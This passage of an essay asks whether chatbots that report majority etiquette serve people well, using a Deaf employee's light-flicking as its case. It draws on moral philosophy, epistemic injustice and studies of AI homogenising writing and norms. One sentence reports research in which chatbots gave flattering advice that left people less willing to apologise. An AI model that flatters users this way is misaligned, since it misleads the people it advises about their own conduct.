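The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from what *is* the case to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. Even an accurate survey of attitudes doesn't entail that anyone should do anything. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm explains why people follow norms, but it doesn't show that they should and isn't meant to.

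Bad norms clearly show that knowing what most people expect doesn't settle what to do. Valentini notes that people in a slave society publicly accept the rules of slavery, but the rules aren't morally valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that norms discriminating against women and minorities can persist even when they are inefficient. *When in Rome…*, a paper on the authority of social norms, rejects the idea that one should always do what the local norm requires. That idea would make right conduct depend entirely on where a person is, and would favour whatever rules already exist.

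The argument from reliance is compatible with Hume's point because it supplies the missing moral principle. "Don't endanger people" is a moral principle, and the local traffic norm only determines which side of the road is dangerous to drive on. Valentini calls this the *deflationary view*, on which norms only change the facts that ordinary moral principles apply to. It implies that a norm gives no reason to act when those principles don't apply. For example, a driver who crosses an empty junction on a red light endangers nobody, and a waiter who knows that a customer never tips isn't counting on a tip.

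Valentini thinks that norms themselves sometimes matter even then. A visitor should take off their shoes in a Hindu temple even if the shoes are new and clean. A camper who borrows a neighbour's pot without asking wrongs the neighbour, even if the camper washes it and puts it back. Valentini argues that this is because people commit themselves to norms, and respecting people includes respecting their commitments. This holds only if the commitments are authentic and morally permissible, and respecting them doesn't burden others too much. Other reasons can still outweigh commitments that meet these conditions.

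A supporter of the deflationary view could reply that wearing shoes in a temple upsets worshippers, which is an ordinary harm. The example of the pot is harder to explain this way, because the pot's owner may never find out.

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), objected to following custom merely because it is custom. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the custom may not suit the person, since "Customs are made for customary circumstances, and customary characters". Someone who follows even a suitable custom without choosing it gets no practice in judging.

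The point about customary circumstances fits the Deaf woman because hearing people developed their ways of starting a meeting for rooms where everyone can hear a raised voice. Mill's worry about practice applies to anyone who asks a chatbot before every dinner party. However, *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) found almost no systematic research on how repeatedly handing decisions to chatbots affects people's ability to make their own.

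### Norms that people could accept

A third group of philosophers holds that a norm binds people only if they have reason to accept it. Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason*, describes social morality as having evolved, much as customs do. But he argues that its authority still has to be justified to everyone it binds, because otherwise some people are just obeying others.

Dietrich and Spiekermann look instead at how a group arrived at its norm. They suggest that a norm may give people a reason to comply if the group chose it freely, or if members defended it with reasons that others could accept. A norm that exists only because members were brainwashed was not freely chosen, and arguably neither was one that they only pretend to support. Requiring free choice could therefore rule out some cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge one another's private views. If a chatbot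 reports only what most people expect, the user can't tell from its answer how the norm came about.

These conditions may be too strict for everyday manners, since nobody can justify passing port to the left rather than the right. Gaus could answer that people need a reason to accept having some rule, and that either direction will do.

Another objection concerns blame. Gaus argues that when people resent a wrong, they presuppose that the wrongdoer had reason to accept the rule. Tahzib, in *Do the reactive attitudes justify public reason?*, replies that it can be fair to resent people for breaking moral rules they had no sufficient reason to endorse. For instance, a man raised to despise outsiders may see no reason to stop insulting them, but the outsiders can still fairly resent his insults. Bláhová (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes, Moral Autonomy, and Rationalized Evil*, defends Gaus by reading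 him more charitably.

### The club and the office

Applied to the light switch, the three views give roughly this advice:

| | At the club | At the office |
|---|---|---|
| Norms matter because others rely on them | Flick the lights, because the regulars look out for it | Agree on the signal first, because colleagues may take it for an electrical fault or a rebuke |
| Norms are only facts about attitudes | Ask whether it would harm anyone, such as a guest who gets migraines from flashing lights | Ask the same question, and give disapproval alone no weight |
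| Norms need reasons that people could accept | Flick the lights, because hearing visitors can easily see the point | Follow a rule against startling people, but not a rule that everyone must call out |

At the club, what most people think is irrelevant on all three views. At the office, it matters only as evidence of what her colleagues think, and it is fairly good evidence in her first week. After a year of working with her, her colleagues may expect different things than most hearing people do, and the chatbot has no way to detect that.

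The answer therefore depends largely on the reference group. If she had asked what the regulars at a Deaf club would think, a well-informed chatbot would have said the opposite and also been right. She can't just pick the group whose answer she prefers, because her choice affects the people in the room. At a wedding where half the guests are Deaf, neither group's norm clearly takes priority, and the hosts would do best to announce the signal.

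Dietrich and Spiekermann's argument from free choice also explains why a hearing visitor should follow the club's rules. Outsiders who deal with a group should respect its right to govern itself. But she isn't an outsider at the office. If her colleagues decided how meetings start without consulting her, she has less reason to follow their norm.

### Many local norms or one shared standard

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defends this sort of local variation. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that societies work despite real and lasting disagreement because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of what is appropriate. They reject the idea that a society's members share some deep goal and disagree only through misunderstanding.

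In Leibo and colleagues' account, what is appropriate depends on context, is often arbitrary and changes over time, and people enforce it by showing approval or disapproval. A comedy forum and a company's support forum need different rules, and the difference doesn't make either set wrong. They therefore doubt that developers should try to align AI with a single set of values, since that may let one group impose its values on the rest. They would rather AI systems act appropriately in as many settings as possible, including unusual ones.

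Two of their distinctions suggest limits to what any chatbot can report. Some norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are *implicit*, meaning that people can't state them as precise rules. A community could write about itself at length and still leave these out. Among friends and family, what is appropriate also depends on their shared history. If two friends take turns paying for dinner, they can't work out whose turn it is from what most people do.

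The theory explains how local norms help people live together, but it doesn't show that every local norm deserves respect. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also stabilise bad behaviour. A small community's rule that women may not speak at meetings is just as local as a rule about the lights. We need a moral principle, or a test of whether the women could accept the rule, to tell the two apart. The theory also helps less when groups with different norms share a room. It does suggest what to do at the office, though, because it holds that people can change what is appropriate among strangers by acting together but not alone.

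### Epistemic injustice

Even a correct answer about most people can harm a community if it makes others less willing to believe its members. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* in 2007 for wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, explain its two main forms:

- **Testimonial injustice:** Listeners give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In Flint, Michigan, officials dismissed residents' complaints about discoloured tap water until researchers found high levels of lead.
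- **Hermeneutical injustice:** People can't make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. Transgender people have often faced this where few others have any idea that gender can vary.

Kay and colleagues argue that generative AI can cause both. A model tends to reproduce the voices most common online, along with their prejudices, and users may trust it more than they trust the people it describes. It can also misrepresent a group because it lacks the cultural background to portray that group accurately. They cite AI-generated group selfies from different historical periods, in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors all smile at the camera like modern Americans. Other harms come from people who use AI to create lies about a group, and from systems that serve some groups badly. For example, African American users in one study had trouble with voice controls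 unless they changed how they spoke.

The answer about the lights could cause a testimonial injustice even though it is true. Suppose the woman explains to her manager that flicking the lights is ordinary politeness among Deaf people. The manager checks with a chatbot, reads that most people find it rude, and decides that she is making excuses. The manager no longer treats her as an authority on her own community's manners. If the chatbot describes deafness only as a medical condition, it may also describe flicking the lights as an aid for disabled people rather than as a matter of manners.

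The concepts may not be missing altogether. Deaf people have them and have written about them, so the gap is in other people's understanding. Kay and colleagues cite the philosopher Gaile Pohlhaus, who described how powerful groups can keep misunderstanding experiences that others have already put into words. Developers may deserve that criticism if they could have used a community's own accounts and didn't, but they are harder to blame if the accounts were never public.

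The evidence for the wider charge is also thin. Kay and colleagues' examples show AI systems making offensive or ignorant mistakes, mostly in 2023, but none measures whether people become less likely to believe members of a community after consulting a chatbot.

#### Didn't books do the same?

Etiquette writers often presented the customs of the well-off as good manners in general, and broadcasters long favoured a few accents. Judge Newsom made a similar point about dictionaries when he defended asking ChatGPT what words mean. One advantage of a chatbot over an old etiquette book is that a reader can ask it about Deaf clubs.

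Kay and colleagues reply that AI spreads its errors on a massive scale, that it seems objective, and that dialogue and education can't correct it as they can correct people. The argument from scale is the weakest, since a national broadcaster could also reach most of a country. AI's apparent objectivity is a better reason for concern. A book of manners has a named author and a date, so readers can guess whose customs it describes.

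Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno compare chatbots with the printing press and add that conversations with chatbots are mostly private. When a newspaper printed an ignorant column about Deaf people, a Deaf association could read it and write in, but it can't read what a chatbot tells a manager about Deaf people. But a developer who accepts a correction can change millions of future answers, while old etiquette books stay on the shelves with their errors.

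### Do chatbots change the norms they report?

A thermometer doesn't warm the room, but a report about a norm can affect the norm, because norms consist partly of beliefs about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 1969 study in which people's beliefs about what society says one should do had the most influence on whether they discriminated. A chatbot that changes such beliefs could start a loop:

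1. It tells users what most people expect.
2. Some of them change their behaviour to match.
3. People write about the behaviour they now see.
4. Developers train the next model on that writing.

A chatbot's wrong answer about a norm could become true if people act on it. If chatbots kept telling Deaf people that everyone dislikes flickering lights, some clubs might stop flickering them, newcomers would never learn the habit, and later text would describe clubs without it.

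Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this loop from *model collapse*, in which models get worse from training on text that other models wrote. Developers can limit model collapse by filtering out machine-written text, but that doesn't help when people wrote the text themselves after a chatbot had changed how they behave. Training only on older text would avoid the loop but preserve old customs, and chatbots already have trouble detecting when a custom has changed.

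#### What researchers have measured

The best evidence concerns writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite: a food, a public figure and a festival. The fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept or ignore them.

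| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = most similar) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Texts that a program matched to the right country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| The same, for the emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The first festival GPT-4o suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. Most Indian participants ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but the suggestions still affected how they described it. For example, one Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while another who had suggestions wrote about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The suggestions moved Indians towards Americans' usual style more than they moved Americans towards Indians' usual style, though both effects were small.

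The email task is the closest of the four to a question of manners, and the program's accuracy fell most on it. But the results are less certain than the paper's statistics imply. The similarity test treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although they came from only 118 people. The difference in public figures, 13 of 24 people against 16 of 36, could easily be chance. The experiment also measured only what people wrote while the suggestions were on the screen, not whether they wrote or behaved differently afterwards.

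Other studies have found effects outside the laboratory. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research showing that words typical of chatbots have become more common in academic writing and podcasts. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-written peer reviews are changing the criteria used to judge scientific papers, including papers written without AI. That is close to a change in a community's norm, but it may have happened because AI did some of the judging, without any human reviewer changing their mind.

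There is less evidence about how people act. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who got flattering advice said they were less willing to apologise, but the researchers didn't check whether they later apologised.

#### What comes from simulations

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, studied whether models' judgements could affect how much people help one another. They gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the first person deserved a good or bad reputation. Nearly all the models approved of helping people with a good reputation and disapproved of refusing them. The models disagreed about how to judge someone who helped or refused a person with a bad reputation.

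The researchers then simulated a population in which everyone judged others by the same rule, and successful behaviour spread by imitation. The table shows how much cooperation each of four standard rules produced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Helping someone with a bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
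| Image score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between the norms of image score and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to stern judging. It produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same opinion of each person, but almost none when people formed their own opinions.

The models' judgements were measured, but the effect on cooperation was only simulated. No people took part, and the simulation assumes everyone has already adopted a model's rule. It shows that the choice of rule could matter a great deal if people adopted it.

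#### What remains conjecture

Nobody has observed the whole loop. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say that its last stage, in which people's more uniform output trains the next model, remains unstudied. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper about the Hakka language, likewise treats the existing studies as evidence that the process is plausible, not as proof that it is causing minority languages to decline.

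A simple calculation shows which missing number matters most. Suppose two communities' ratings of an act differ by d, and chatbots report only a fraction c of that difference. With each new generation of models, people in both communities move a fraction a of the way towards what chatbots report about them. The difference then becomes

d × (1 − a × (1 − c))

Suppose chatbots report differences between communities as half their real size, as they did for countries in the 90-society study. If people move 10% of the way toward the norms chatbots report with each generation of models, 60% of the original difference is left after ten generations. If they move 1% of the way, 95% is left. No study has measured how far people move when the norms concern manners. The calculation also leaves out everything else that keeps communities different, such as members learning manners mostly from one another.

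Some research suggests the effect depends on how people use AI. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writing to show how one shared assistant can make each person easier to understand while making everyone's language more alike. Assistants that adapt to each writer can preserve more variety. In experiments reviewed in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups mixing people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

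Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno predict that behaviour will become most uniform where a few similar models dominate and users have little access to other advice. If they are right, a Deaf club that meets every week is fairly safe from this effect, because its members see that nobody minds when someone flickers the lights. People who rarely meet others like themselves are more at risk, including some of the autistic adults who ask chatbots about manners because they have few other people to ask.
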